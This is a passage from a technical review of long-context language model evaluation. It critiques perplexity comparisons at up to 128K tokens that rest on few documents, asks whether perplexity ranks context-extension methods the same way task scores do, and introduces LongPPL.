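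Part of the test-time training model's lead over full attention is unrelated to long context. At 128K, the model had a lower loss at every position in the text, but most of its advantage came from the earlier tokens, and it was ahead even in the first 1K, before any update had taken place. Near the end of the text, where memory should matter most, the two were almost level. The plain sliding window did far worse there, so the updates do seem to preserve something useful.

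They did not preserve the needles. Tandon and colleagues gave the 128K versions three retrieval tasks from RULER. These are the results for the easiest, in which the model has to find a passkey:

| Input length | Share of text in an 8K window | Full attention | Sliding window alone | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16K | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32K | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
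| 64K | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 128K | 6.25% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

The values in the last two columns follow the share of the text in the window almost exactly, which suggests that both models found the passkey only when it was still in the window. Results on the harder tasks were similar. At 128K, full attention found a number 86% of the time and a long random identifier 64% of the time, compared with 5% and 3% for test-time training.

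The models with low loss were not always good at retrieval. At 128K, test-time training had the lowest loss of the seven designs but was no better at retrieval than the sliding window it was built on. Another design, which has one full-attention layer for every five sliding-window layers, also had a lower loss with each increase in context, but it found the passkey only 21% of the time at 128K.

Tandon and colleagues attribute the result to compression. The updates retain what helps predict the rest of the text and drop details that seem irrelevant, and a needle is designed to be irrelevant. The test is therefore especially hard for this kind of model, which might do better on questions about a book's main characters or plot. But readers also ask about details that an author mentions only once, and these, like a needle, do little to help predict the pages that follow.

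## A 128K-token comparison scored on ten documents

Researchers often measure perplexity at very long context lengths on so few documents that the figures become unreliable. In *Long-Context Language Modeling with Parallel Context Encoding*, Yen, Gao and Chen (2024) compared their method, CEPE, with StreamingLLM and YaRN on inputs of up to 128K tokens, but at 128K they used only ten documents from each source.

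CEPE adds a much smaller model, an encoder, to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On long inputs, Llama 2 processes the last 4,096 tokens. The encoder processes everything before them in separate chunks of 256 tokens, and additional attention layers let Llama 2 use the encoder's output. Each chunk has its own position numbers, so even long inputs stay within the range of positions used in training. The researchers trained the encoder and the new layers on sequences of 8,192 tokens and left Llama 2's weights unchanged.

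They measured perplexity on five sources. YaRN-64K and YaRN-128K are versions of Llama 2 that YaRN's developers extended to those lengths:

| Input length | Model | arXiv papers | Books | PG-19 | Mathematical text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | StreamingLLM | 2.740 | 6.327 | 7.783 | 2.437 | 1.806 |
| 32K | StreamingLLM | 2.752 | 6.358 | 7.627 | 2.503 | 1.853 |
| 32K | YaRN-64K | 2.359 | 5.884 | 6.809 | 2.193 | 1.640 |
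| 32K | CEPE | 2.421 | 6.015 | 7.204 | 2.218 | 1.702 |
| 128K | StreamingLLM | 2.371 | 5.058 | 6.681 | 2.270 | 1.280 |
| 128K | YaRN-128K | 2.359 | 5.270 | 6.306 | 2.242 | 1.264 |
| 128K | CEPE | 2.217 | 4.869 | 6.305 | 2.099 | 1.266 |

At 128K tokens, CEPE had clearly the lowest perplexity on three sources and nearly tied with YaRN-128K on the other two. It was also 9.9 times as fast as YaRN-128K and used 39 GB of memory, compared with 236 GB for YaRN-128K. Yen and colleagues concluded that CEPE's perplexity keeps improving up to 128K, far beyond its training length. The perplexities depend much more on which documents the researchers chose than the speed and memory figures do.

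### From 128 documents to ten

For inputs of up to 32K tokens, Yen and colleagues took 5,000 sequences per source from documents of at least 32,768 tokens. They scored only the last 256 tokens of each sequence, which gave 1.28 million scored tokens per source. At 128K, they used ten sequences per source, each from a different document of at least 131,072 tokens, which gave only 2,560 scored tokens per source.

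They give two reasons for scoring only ten documents, the computation required and the scarcity of long documents. The computation was considerable, since YaRN-128K needed four GPUs at this length. Scarcity is probably a bigger problem for papers and code than for books. PG-19 must contain thousands of books this long, but most are in the dataset's training set, and YaRN's developers had trained their models on PG-19.

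Yen and colleagues cite *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) for their choice of ten documents. *YaRN* used ten random documents of at least 128K tokens from Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical text. It scored whole documents with a sliding window, so at full length the ten documents provided about 1.3 million scored tokens. Yen and colleagues scored only 1/512 as much of each of their documents.

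The YaRN evaluation was broadly a reduced version of the one in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), which used 128 Proof-pile documents and all 100 books in the PG-19 test set, at lengths of up to 32K tokens.

Peng and colleagues cut their ten documents to each length they tested and scored all the remaining text. The perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter YaRN-128K fell from 3.56 at 8K tokens to 2.37 at 128K. The 8K figure covers only the opening of each document, while most of the text behind the 128K figure comes later. This scoring method therefore can't separate the benefit of longer context from any difference in difficulty between openings and later passages.

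### Easier documents at 128K

StreamingLLM provides a check on whether the ten documents resemble the 5,000 sequences, because it has the same amount of text available at every length. According to the appendix of the CEPE paper, its cache held four sink tokens and 2,044 recent ones. Its memory use was 20.0 GB at 8K, 32K and 128K.

Between 8K and 32K, StreamingLLM's loss changed by at most 0.027 nats per token on any of the five sources, and it rose slightly on four. Between 32K and 128K, it fell on all five. Perplexity on arXiv papers fell from 2.752 to 2.371, equivalent to a drop in loss of 0.149 nats per token. Perplexity on code fell from 1.853 to 1.280, a drop in loss of 0.370 nats.

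StreamingLLM gained almost nothing when its input grew from 8K to 32K, so the longer input is unlikely to explain the fall in perplexity at 128K. A much more likely explanation is that the ten documents were easier to predict. This could be chance, since there were only ten, or documents this long may be a different kind of text. An arXiv paper of 131,072 tokens is probably a thesis or a book, and a code file that long may be mostly repetitive data.

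All the models scored the same tokens at a given length, so subtracting a model's loss from StreamingLLM's removes much of the effect of easy or hard documents. What remains is the model's lead over StreamingLLM, here in nats per token:

| Model and input length | arXiv papers | Books | PG-19 | Mathematical text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPE, 32K | 0.128 | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.121 | 0.085 |
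| CEPE, 128K | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.011 |
| YaRN-64K, 32K | 0.154 | 0.077 | 0.113 | 0.132 | 0.122 |
| YaRN-128K, 128K | 0.005 | −0.041 | 0.058 | 0.012 | 0.013 |

Between 32K and 128K tokens, CEPE's lead shrank on four sources and stayed about the same on PG-19. If CEPE had benefited from the additional 96K tokens, its lead should have grown, other things being equal, so its falling perplexity is not evidence that it used the additional text. The smaller lead does not show that the text did any harm either, since the ten documents may offer less to gain from distant passages.

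YaRN lost even more of its lead. On arXiv papers, the gap between YaRN-128K and StreamingLLM was 0.005 nats, about a thirtieth of the shift that came with the new documents. On books, StreamingLLM did better than YaRN-128K (5.058 against 5.270), although it could access at most a few thousand tokens and YaRN-128K could access all 131,072.

The difference between the YaRN-64K and YaRN-128K models explains only a small part of the change. When Peng and colleagues tested both on the same documents at 32K, the 128K version had a perplexity of 2.70 and the 64K version 2.65, a difference of 0.019 nats. YaRN-128K may work badly near its maximum length, or the ten documents may have happened to suit the other methods, but ten documents are too few to tell.

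### Comparing methods on the same documents

Yen and colleagues could reply that the 128K comparison is still fair because every method received the same ten documents, so an easy document would lower every method's perplexity without changing their ranking.

*Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) tested a way of compressing a model's cache on 20 chunks of PG-19 text at 64K tokens. Perplexity varied widely between chunks, with a mean of about 9 and a standard deviation of 2.24, but compression changed it by no more than 0.010 on any chunk. Because both versions were scored on the same text, 20 chunks were enough to show that compression had almost no effect on average.

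But those were two versions of the same model, and one closely imitated the other. CEPE, StreamingLLM and YaRN-128K handle distant text quite differently, so the gaps between them probably vary much more from document to document.

A sign test is a simple way to check whether one method is consistently better. It counts the documents on which method A has lower loss than method B. If the two were equally good, each document would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a result at least as lopsided as nine to one, in either direction, would be

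2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 22/1,024 ≈ 0.02

If two methods were equally likely to win on each document, the probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to two would be 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 0.11. By the usual 5% standard, a method therefore has to win on at least nine of the ten documents. The CEPE results are averages, so readers can't tell how many documents each method won, and a single document could produce a lead in the average.

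The sign test ignores the size of each win. A t-test uses it, and with ten documents the average gap must be at least 0.72 times the standard deviation of the gaps to pass. On arXiv papers, StreamingLLM's deficit of 0.005 nats against YaRN-128K would pass only if the standard deviation were below about 0.007 nats. CEPE's lead of 0.062 nats over YaRN-128K on the same papers would pass with a standard deviation of up to 0.087 nats. CEPE's lead may well be real, but StreamingLLM's deficit probably can't be distinguished from zero.

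Over 2,560 tokens, a gap of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 13 nats. Three names like Marsden would be enough to produce that gap if one method's loss on each name were 4.6 nats higher than the other's.

An implementation detail can make a bigger difference than this gap. The original StreamingLLM code updates the cache after every token. That was too slow for an evaluation this large, so Yen and colleagues updated it every 2,048 tokens, which probably gave many tokens more context. At 8K, this change alone lowered perplexity on arXiv papers from 2.823 to 2.740 (0.030 nats).

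### Why 2,560 tokens count for far fewer

The 2,560 tokens may not be a large enough sample, because tokens from the same document are not independent. If the last 256 tokens of a document fall in a list of references, most of them may be easy to predict, and a method that is better at continuing the list's format gains on every line. A different document might have given the opposite result.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, discusses the same problem in tests that ask several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the standard error was 1.34 points when the calculation allowed for related questions and 0.44 when it treated them as independent. If every document contributes the same number of tokens, the correction in Miller amounts to multiplying the variance of the average by

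1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of scored tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between two tokens from the same document. With m = 256 and an assumed correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 13.75. The 2,560 tokens would then be worth about 186 independent ones. For a comparison of two methods, the same formula applies to the differences in their losses.

Adding documents would help more than scoring more tokens per document. If the correlation stayed at 0.05 however far apart the tokens were, even an unlimited number of tokens from ten documents would be worth only 200 independent ones. But distant passages of a book are probably less related than neighboring sentences, so scoring whole documents, as Peng and colleagues did, should be worth more than 200 independent tokens.

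Researchers still use small samples at this length, though some now calculate the uncertainty properly. *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026) scores the last 512 tokens of 16 PG-19 books at 32K, 12 at 64K and 8 at 128K. It computes a confidence interval for the difference between two methods by repeatedly resampling whole books, which keeps each book's tokens together. Resampling cannot make up for having only eight books at 128K, where a sign test would require a win on every book to reach significance.

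### Scoring the same tokens twice

Fang and colleagues' long-short difference avoids the problem of changing documents because it scores the same token with a short and a long context. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) had already made this comparison with averages, using a code model with an 8K context window.

The researchers downloaded ten code repositories in each of ten programming languages. All had a license that the training data excluded, so the model should not have seen them. For each language, they joined the files into one document, cut it into 8K-token chunks and scored the last 1K tokens of every chunk twice. The model received only the last 2K tokens of the chunk in the first run, including the 1K being scored, and all 8K in the second.

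| Language | Perplexity, 2K window | Perplexity, 8K window | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 1.73 | 1.43 | 0.190 |
| JavaScript | 1.98 | 1.68 | 0.164 |
| C++ | 2.01 | 1.79 | 0.116 |
| Ruby | 2.16 | 2.02 | 0.067 |
| C | 1.71 | 1.61 | 0.060 |

Perplexity also fell in the other five languages. If longer context made no difference, the probability of perplexity falling in all ten would be about 0.002. Both runs used the same model and scored the same tokens, so the improvement must come from the text between 2K and 8K tokens back. Scoring only the end of each chunk also kept the early token curse from further disadvantaging the 2K window.

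Yen and colleagues could have done the same by scoring the last 256 tokens of their ten documents with both 32K and 128K tokens of context. StreamingLLM should then have shown almost no change, and any improvement in CEPE would have come from the additional text. The 32K run would take much less compute than the 128K run because its input is a quarter as long. Ten documents might still be too few for a precise estimate, since distant pages help prediction more in some texts than in others. The method also measures only how much each model improves, so a model that predicts badly from short contexts could improve a great deal and still be worse than its competitors.

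Without such a comparison, it is easy to overstate the benefit of longer context. In the cache-compression study, perplexity on PG-19 was about 9.0 at 64K and 7.2 at 128K, and *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* attributes the fall to longer context. That is a gain of 0.22 nats from one doubling, while the three models in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* gained only about half as much from all five doublings between 2K and 64K combined. Most of the fall probably comes from scoring different text at the two lengths.

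*Internalizer* (2026) partly avoids this by evaluating each document at every length it reaches, up to 16,384 tokens. Many of its documents are too short for the longest settings, so it also includes a set of 32 that all reach the maximum.

### CEPE and YaRN on tasks

CEPE has low perplexity at 128K tokens, but its results on the needle-in-a-haystack test don't suggest that it handles such long inputs well. It found the needle perfectly at around 10K tokens, close to its training length, and at some lengths around 14K, but struggled at others. Yen and colleagues think the likely cause is the mismatch between training and test lengths.

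The CEPE paper also adapts the method to Llama 2's chat model and tests it on NarrativeQA, where 94% of the examples exceed 32K tokens. The original chat model scored 17.1 with 2K tokens. CEPE raised the score to 21.6 with 32K tokens and 21.9 with the whole text, so nearly all of the gain came within the first 32K tokens.

In a test with much shorter inputs, perplexity and task performance diverged in a way that small samples of documents can't explain. With 4,096 tokens of input and 5,000 sequences per source, CEPE and the original Llama 2 had almost the same perplexity (2.579 and 2.597 on arXiv papers, for example). Yen and colleagues then gave both models worked examples of classification tasks. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, Llama 2 was right 48.0% of the time with two examples and 87.7% with 40. CEPE got 47.5% with two examples in Llama 2's own input and 38 in the encoder.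 The additional examples helped CEPE on most of the other classification tasks, but rarely as much as when Llama 2 read them directly. The researchers suggest that a model needs to relate the examples to one another, which CEPE cannot do because its encoder reads each chunk separately.

CEPE did better when the chunks were passages retrieved from Wikipedia to help answer a question. With 60 passages, it answered 34.1% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 30.6% for a version of Llama 2 extended to 32K tokens. The answer is often in a single passage, so reading the passages separately hurts accuracy less.

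Peng and colleagues suggested that perplexity may be a poor guide to whether a model can attend to all of its input. The perplexity of the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama rose from 2.37 at 96K tokens to 2.54 at 128K, yet the model could still retrieve a passkey from 128K tokens of text. They also noted that the 64K and 128K versions of the smaller YaRN model had similar perplexities but different passkey accuracies, 96.3% and 99.4%. The Code Llama result is better evidence than the YaRN comparison. With ten attempts at each length, the two YaRN percentages match 3 failures in 80 attempts and 1 in 160, which is too few to show that the models differ.

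## Do perplexity and task scores rank extended models alike?

A developer who has extended a model in several ways could save a lot of work if perplexity ranked the versions in the same order as task scores. Two early studies found that the rankings differ. A later, better-controlled study found that they agree, though much of the agreement came from methods that had failed outright.

### The lowest perplexity and the worst retrieval

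*Giraffe* extended the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which accepts 2,048 tokens, by training it further on samples of 4,096 tokens with different position encodings. Two versions use linear scaling, another name for position interpolation, and divide every position by 4 or by 16. Another uses a truncated basis, which leaves RoPE's fast pairs unchanged, stops the slowest ones and gives those in between a single slow speed. The researchers hoped that training would then expose the model to nearly all the angles it would need on longer inputs.

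They measured perplexity on the last 256 tokens of held-out texts. In their retrieval test, the model reads many lines that each pair a label with a number, then has to give the number for one label. They also asked questions about Wikipedia articles after changing the numerical answers in the text, so that a model could not answer from memory.

| Measure | Linear scaling by 4 | Linear scaling by 16 | Truncated basis |
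|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity at 4K | 3.66 | 3.66 | 3.46 |
| Retrieval at 4,200 tokens | 56% | 56% | 18% |
| Perplexity at 8K | 3.79 | 3.97 | 3.78 |
| Retrieval at 7,100 tokens | 36% | 40% | 4% |
| Altered questions at 7,500 tokens | 62% | 70% | 46% |
| Perplexity at 16K | 14,902 | 5.43 | 15,793 |
| Retrieval at 16,000 tokens | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Altered questions at 15,000 tokens | 0% | 68% | 0% |

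The truncated basis had the lowest perplexity at every length up to 8K and by far the worst retrieval. At 8K it led scaling by 4 by only 0.003 nats, effectively a tie, yet it found 4% of the numbers while scaling by 4 found 36%. The retrieval scores are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per length. A gap of 18 correct answers to 2 is too large to be chance, but the gap between 36% and 40% could be. (Another table in the paper gives the model with scaling by 4 a score of 64% at this length, which would widen its lead over the truncated basis.) The truncated basis did better on the questions about articles, where it matched or beat the other two at about 3,800 tokens and fell behind only at 7,500.

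At 4K the truncated basis had a clear lead in perplexity, 0.056 nats, but this had little to do with long context. With 512 tokens of input, its perplexity was already 3.79, compared with 4.06 for both linear scaling by 4 and the original LLaMA. It was better at predicting from recent text, though the researchers do not explain why. Between 512 tokens and 8K, its perplexity barely changed, while linear scaling's fell from 4.06 to 3.79. If the scored tokens were similar at each length, ranking the models by how much they improved with longer inputs would have favored linear scaling, as the retrieval test did.

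In one case, perplexity also made a model look worse than its task score did. With scaling by 16, the model's perplexity at 24K was 8.73, more than twice its value at 4K, but an instruction-tuned version still answered 56% of the altered questions correctly. Perplexity was a reliable sign only of complete failure, as the models answered no questions correctly when it rose above 10,000.

### Three long-context models on 50 books

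*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* compared three existing models. Two are versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, one extended to 128K tokens with YaRN and the other to 100K with LongLoRA, a method that reduces computation by limiting attention to blocks of text during training. The third is Yi, which has 6 billion parameters and a 200K window. The researchers cut 50 books from the PG-19 test set into chunks of 76K tokens, the longest input their machine could process. They also scored the original Llama 2, which predicted each token from the previous 4,000 tokens.

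The study calls its results perplexities, but by the formula in its appendix they are average losses. *LongLoRA* (2023) reports perplexities of about 8 on PG-19, which fits this reading. The table gives both measures:

| Model | Average loss | Perplexity | Meeting summaries | Questions on stories | Same, 64K to 128K tokens | Line retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 1.878 | 6.5 | 19.8 | 16.8 | 17.5 | 6.5% |
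| LongLoRA | 2.002 | 7.4 | 21.5 | 18.4 | 23.2 | 48.5% |
| Yi | 2.069 | 7.9 | 20.5 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 38% |
| Llama 2, last 4K only | 1.935 | 6.9 | – | – | – | – |

The summary and question-answering scores measure how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer. In the retrieval test, 3,200 lines each name a person and that person's cat, and the model has to name one of the cats. YaRN had the lowest loss but got only 13 of 200 right. LongLoRA did best on every task.

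Three models are too few to establish the researchers' conclusion that perplexity and long-text understanding are uncorrelated. There are only six ways to rank three models, so two unrelated measures would rank them identically one time in six.

Yi's last place in perplexity is also weak evidence that it predicts the books worse than the other models, because Yi has its own tokenizer. According to its technical report, *Yi* (2024), the vocabulary has 64,000 tokens, twice as many as Llama 2's. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually splits a text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss on each. If Yi's tokenizer produced 3.2% fewer tokens from these books, Yi would tie with LongLoRA on loss per word, and with 9.2% fewer it would tie with YaRN.

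YaRN and LongLoRA share a tokenizer and a base model, but their training text differs. Peng and colleagues trained the YaRN model for 600 steps on PG-19 itself, while LongLoRA's developers used RedPajama, a general mix of web pages, books and code. Training on old books should help a model predict other old books, but not recall the names of cats. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* tested models extended with the same two methods, and YaRN's loss was already 0.14 nats lower with 2K tokens of context. Its lead in the 76K test was 0.12 nats, so distant text probably contributed nothing to that lead.

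Training length may explain some of YaRN's trouble with retrieval, because Peng and colleagues trained the model on 64K-token segments and the test was longer. But the same model had found 99.4% of passkeys in inputs of up to 128K tokens. A passkey stands out from the repetitive filler around it, whereas in this test the model has to tell each cat apart from 3,199 others.

Another objection to the Llama 2 result, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the sliding window lowers its loss, because the other models start every chunk with no context. This effect is probably small, since only the first 4,000 tokens of each 76,000-token chunk, about 5%, have less context than Llama 2 gets. Even if the loss on those tokens were 0.2 nats higher on average, the average over the whole chunk would rise by only about 0.01 nats, compared with Llama 2's lead of 0.067 over LongLoRA.

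That lead is the study's most useful finding because LongLoRA is an extended Llama 2, and both models scored the same books with the same tokenizer. The extension appears to have harmed ordinary prediction more than the additional 72K tokens of text helped it. *LongLoRA* reports some loss of quality on short inputs and attributes it to position interpolation. A developer who chose by perplexity would have kept the original model, even though only about 5% of the lines in the retrieval test fit in its context and the extended model found nearly half the names.

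### Ten ways to extend one model

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* suggests that earlier studies missed the connection between perplexity and task scores because they compared models that differed in base model and training data. The study extended the context window of one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 4K to 32K tokens in ten ways (to 64K in one case). The methods that needed further training all used one billion tokens from the same mix of long documents and the same learning rate.

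Six of the methods use exact attention, in which each token can attend to all earlier ones. They are position interpolation, YaRN, CLEX (which learns how to rescale RoPE's rotation speeds) and three versions of NTK scaling. One NTK version has no further training, one is trained on sequences of 32K tokens, and one on sequences of 64K. The other four methods are approximate. LM-Infinite attends to the first few tokens and a window of recent ones. Self-Extend gives nearby tokens their exact positions but makes groups of distant tokens share one. Landmark attention summarizes each block of text with a special token and selects a few blocks to attend to. LongLoRA counts as approximate because it is trained block by block, though it uses full attention when tested.

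| Method | Perplexity on PG-19 at 32K | Needle | LongBench | RULER at 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK, trained at 32K | 5.79 | 83.7 | 35.3 | 59.4 |
| CLEX | 5.82 | 71.1 | 33.5 | 52.2 |
| YaRN | 5.93 | 46.7 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| NTK, trained at 64K | 5.93 | 69.1 | 34.3 | 60.0 |
| Position interpolation | 5.95 | 42.1 | 33.5 | 57.7 |
| Self-Extend (no training) | 6.11 | 25.8 | 33.6 | 29.5 |
| LM-Infinite (no training) | 6.71 | 23.9 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
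| Landmark attention | 8.13 | 50.9 | 28.2 | 13.6 |
| LongLoRA | 9.89 | 20.3 | 23.3 | 3.5 |
| NTK, no training | 14.52 | 18.8 | 25.5 | 0.7 |

The methods at the top of the table mostly do well on tasks, and those at the bottom mostly do badly. The researchers describe a strong correlation for most methods and show it in scatter plots, but they give no coefficients. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from their results. A value of −1 means that ordering the methods from lowest to highest perplexity also orders them from highest to lowest task score. The last column is for a classification test with up to 1,000 worked examples in the input.

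| Methods included | Needle | LongBench | RULER | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.64 |
| The six that score above 15 on RULER | −0.99 | −0.29 | −0.49 | +0.32 |
| The five with exact attention and further training | −0.97 | −0.53 | −0.10 | +0.82 |

The correlations are strong across all ten methods. But four of the ten performed very poorly at 32K, with RULER scores below 15, and these four also have the highest perplexities. Without them, the correlation with RULER falls by almost half, and the correlation with LongBench by about two thirds. Among the five methods that a developer would seriously consider, perplexity has almost no relation to the order on RULER. On the test with many examples, the ranking by perplexity is nearly the reverse of the ranking by score, though only 4.5 points separate the best method from the worst.

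YaRN and the NTK model trained at 64K have the same perplexity, 5.93, but their RULER scores are 37 and 60. Position interpolation has a slightly higher perplexity than YaRN but scores 21 points higher on RULER. RULER has 13 tasks with 500 examples each, so gaps of this size are not noise. The perplexities of the five methods, by contrast, are all within 0.027 nats of one another.

Differences that small can easily change with the choice of text. The study's summary table lists a perplexity of 5.85 for both YaRN and position interpolation, instead of the 5.93 and 5.95 in its detailed results. With those figures, the correlation with RULER among the five methods is +0.21. With perplexity on Proof-pile, the collection of mathematical text, the correlation is −0.41.

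The correlation with the needle test holds up much better, at −0.67 and −0.82 with the same two substitutions. This may be partly because the needle score covers inputs longer than 32K. Position interpolation has a needle score of only 42.1, yet it found 97% or more of the single needles in RULER at 32K and none at 64K. Methods that keep working beyond their training length thus seem to score higher on the needle test. Three of the five keep working beyond that length, including the two with the lowest perplexity. With five methods, it is hard to tell whether this is a coincidence.

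LongBench is a weak test of long context in this study. The original Llama 2, which received at most 4K tokens of each input, scored 32.9, and eight of the ten extended versions scored lower or gained less than one point. The researchers note that the inputs average only about 7,500 words. A correlation between perplexity and LongBench scores therefore mostly reflects which methods damaged the model's existing abilities.

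Two design choices also affect the ranking. The researchers searched for good NTK scaling settings by measuring perplexity on two PG-19 books but left the other methods at their original settings, so NTK's lead in perplexity partly results from tuning. The common training recipe also suited LongLoRA badly. With its developers' own recipe and data, LongLoRA reached a perplexity of 7.32 instead of 9.89. This mismatch probably explains why LongLoRA came first on every task in the comparison with YaRN and Yi but close to last here. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed recipe may put some methods at a disadvantage.

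They single out LM-Infinite as an exception. Its perplexity of 6.71 at 32K is only 0.06 nats worse than that of the original Llama 2 at 4K, but its RULER score fell from 81 at 4K to 12 at 32K. For methods that use approximate attention, they recommend also testing task performance at several lengths.

A smaller rerun with Phi-2, a model with a 2K window, produced another exception. Across six methods at 32K, the rank correlation between Proof-pile perplexity and RULER score was −0.94. But Self-Extend and the NTK model trained at 64K had nearly the same perplexity, 3.48 and 3.47, while their RULER scores were 7.8 and 25.7. Perplexity had separated the failed methods from the working ones with Llama 2, but it did not with Phi-2.

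Liu and colleagues credit the controlled study with re-establishing perplexity as a measure of long-context modeling. That is fair for discarding extensions that have broken the model, but much less so for choosing among the rest, which is usually the harder decision. Fang and colleagues report stronger correlations when they score only tokens that depend on distant text. *Cracks in the Foundation*, a controlled comparison of architectures, found that loss did not correlate with long-context ability.

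### Position interpolation on books and arithmetic

Position interpolation is one of the methods for which perplexity and retrieval first seemed to agree. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) explain why a model needs it in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*. The strength of attention between two tokens is a sum of waves that varies with the distance between them. Training keeps this sum small only at the distances it covers, so the sum can become much larger beyond them. In one example, a curve stays between about −1 and 1 over the first 2,048 positions but exceeds 8,000 further out.

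Chen and colleagues compared interpolation with simply training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on longer inputs, and interpolation did better on both perplexity and retrieval. After 10,000 steps of ordinary training, the model had a perplexity of 7.69 on PG-19 at 8K, worse than the original model's 7.20 at 2K, and it could find a passkey no more than 2,560 tokens back. With interpolation and only 1,000 steps, perplexity was 6.95, and the model could find a passkey anywhere in the 8K input. The retrieval standard was lenient, since a success rate of 20% at a given distance was enough.

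The same paper also contains an early sign that perplexity and task scores can disagree on short inputs. The version extended to 32K had a perplexity of 7.23 on 2K inputs, close to the original model's 7.20. But accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from 76.1% to 64.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ may require close attention to word order. Scores on the other four short tests fell by 1.7 to 5.6 points.

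*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* offers an explanation for such losses. If interpolation divides positions by 4, tokens four positions apart get the spacing that adjacent tokens had before. The model can then cover four times the distance, but with a quarter of the precision. The researchers argue that this works for ordinary language because the connections in a longer text resemble a stretched version of those in a shorter one. Connections in arithmetic don't stretch this way, because the answer to each problem depends on the exact positions of a few nearby digits, however many problems the sequence contains.

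To test this, they joined random problems with numbers of one to five digits into long sequences and gave them to Llama 2. The model read each sequence in a single pass, and an answer counted as correct only if the model's first choice was right for every token in it. These are the perplexities at different places in the sequence:

| Setting | First 2K tokens | 2K to 4K | 4K to 8K | 8K to 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
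| Original model | 2.09 | 2.05 | above 100 | above 100 |
| Interpolation to 8K | 5.26 | 4.70 | 4.39 | – |
| Interpolation to 16K | 18.37 | 16.54 | 15.80 | 15.38 |

With interpolation to 16K, perplexity kept falling along the sequence, although few answers were right. Perplexity on the answer tokens was about 16, which means the correct token typically had a probability of about 6%, compared with 10% for a blind guess.

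The interpolation itself hurt the model's performance, as expected from the loss of precision. The model did slightly worse on the first 2K tokens, where the original model had no difficulty, so the problems' distance into the sequence does not explain its poor results.

It is less clear that the difference comes from testing arithmetic. The researchers contrast their results with those of Chen and colleagues, whose interpolated models had a perplexity of about 7 on books. But those models had received 1,000 steps of further training, and the researchers mention none in describing their arithmetic test. Before further training, Chen and colleagues' model had a perplexity of 16.10 on PG-19 when extended by the same factor of four. Its loss was 0.8 nats higher than the original model's on short inputs, while the loss on arithmetic rose by about 2 nats. Loss does seem to rise more on arithmetic,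 but further training might reverse most of that increase too.

The original model's perplexity is also suspiciously low. The digits in the problems are random, so no model can do better than guess, which gives a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit, or about 14 nats for two numbers averaging three digits each. If a problem is roughly 15 tokens long, perplexity could not be below about 2.5 even if the model predicted everything else perfectly, yet the reported value is 2.05. The overall figures may therefore leave out some of the tokens, though this would not affect the comparison between the answer tokens and a blind guess.

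A perplexity of 15.38 is very poor compared with the same model's 2.05 within its original window, and an evaluator who made that comparison would have suspected a problem before checking any answers. The fall from above 100 looks impressive mainly because the starting point was a model that had stopped working.

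## LongPPL: scoring only the words that need long context

In the arithmetic test from *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, the failure became obvious once the researchers scored the answer digits separately. Fang and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary documents, where the answers aren't marked. Their measure, LongPPL, is perplexity computed only on what they call key tokens, which a strong model predicts well when given the whole document but much worse when given only recent text.

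### Answer tokens in a retrieval task

Fang and colleagues began with LongEval, a retrieval test like the one in *Giraffe*. The model has to find the line with a given label and report the number on that line. The standard answer repeats the question's wording before giving the number. A model can predict that wording from the question just above it, so only the number depends on finding the right line.

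They tested Yi and a version of Llama 2 extended to 64K tokens with CLEX at 15 prompt lengths, and computed perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the answer. These are some of the results:

| Prompt length | Yi: accuracy | Yi: perplexity on number / rest | CLEX: accuracy | CLEX: perplexity on number / rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 100% | 1.49 / 2.15 | 82% | 1.31 / 2.22 |
| 7K | 76% | 1.91 / 2.18 | 58% | 1.47 / 2.10 |
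| 15K | 60% | 2.28 / 2.25 | 50% | 1.63 / 2.14 |
| 21K | 44% | 2.11 / 2.21 | 24% | 2.23 / 2.18 |
| 28K | 48% | 2.08 / 2.24 | 24% | 2.59 / 2.24 |

Across all 15 lengths, the correlation between accuracy and perplexity on the number is −0.91 for Yi and −0.93 for CLEX. For the other tokens, Fang and colleagues' own figures give −0.74 for Yi and −0.35 for CLEX, so their claim that these tokens show almost no correlation is an overstatement for Yi. Perplexity on those tokens hardly changes, though. While Yi's accuracy fell by more than half, its loss on them varied by only 0.07 nats, compared with 0.49 on the number.

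These correlations are within a single model, and perplexity on the number was less reliable for comparing the two models. At six of the 15 lengths, the model with the lower perplexity on the number was less accurate. With 2K prompts, for example, CLEX had the lower perplexity but got 82% right, while Yi got everything right. Fang and colleagues consider two possible reasons why perplexity fails, that it averages over the wrong tokens or that log-likelihood is itself a poor measure, and they argue for the first. Choosing the right tokens clearly helps, but it did not always rank these two models correctly.

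### Finding key tokens in ordinary text

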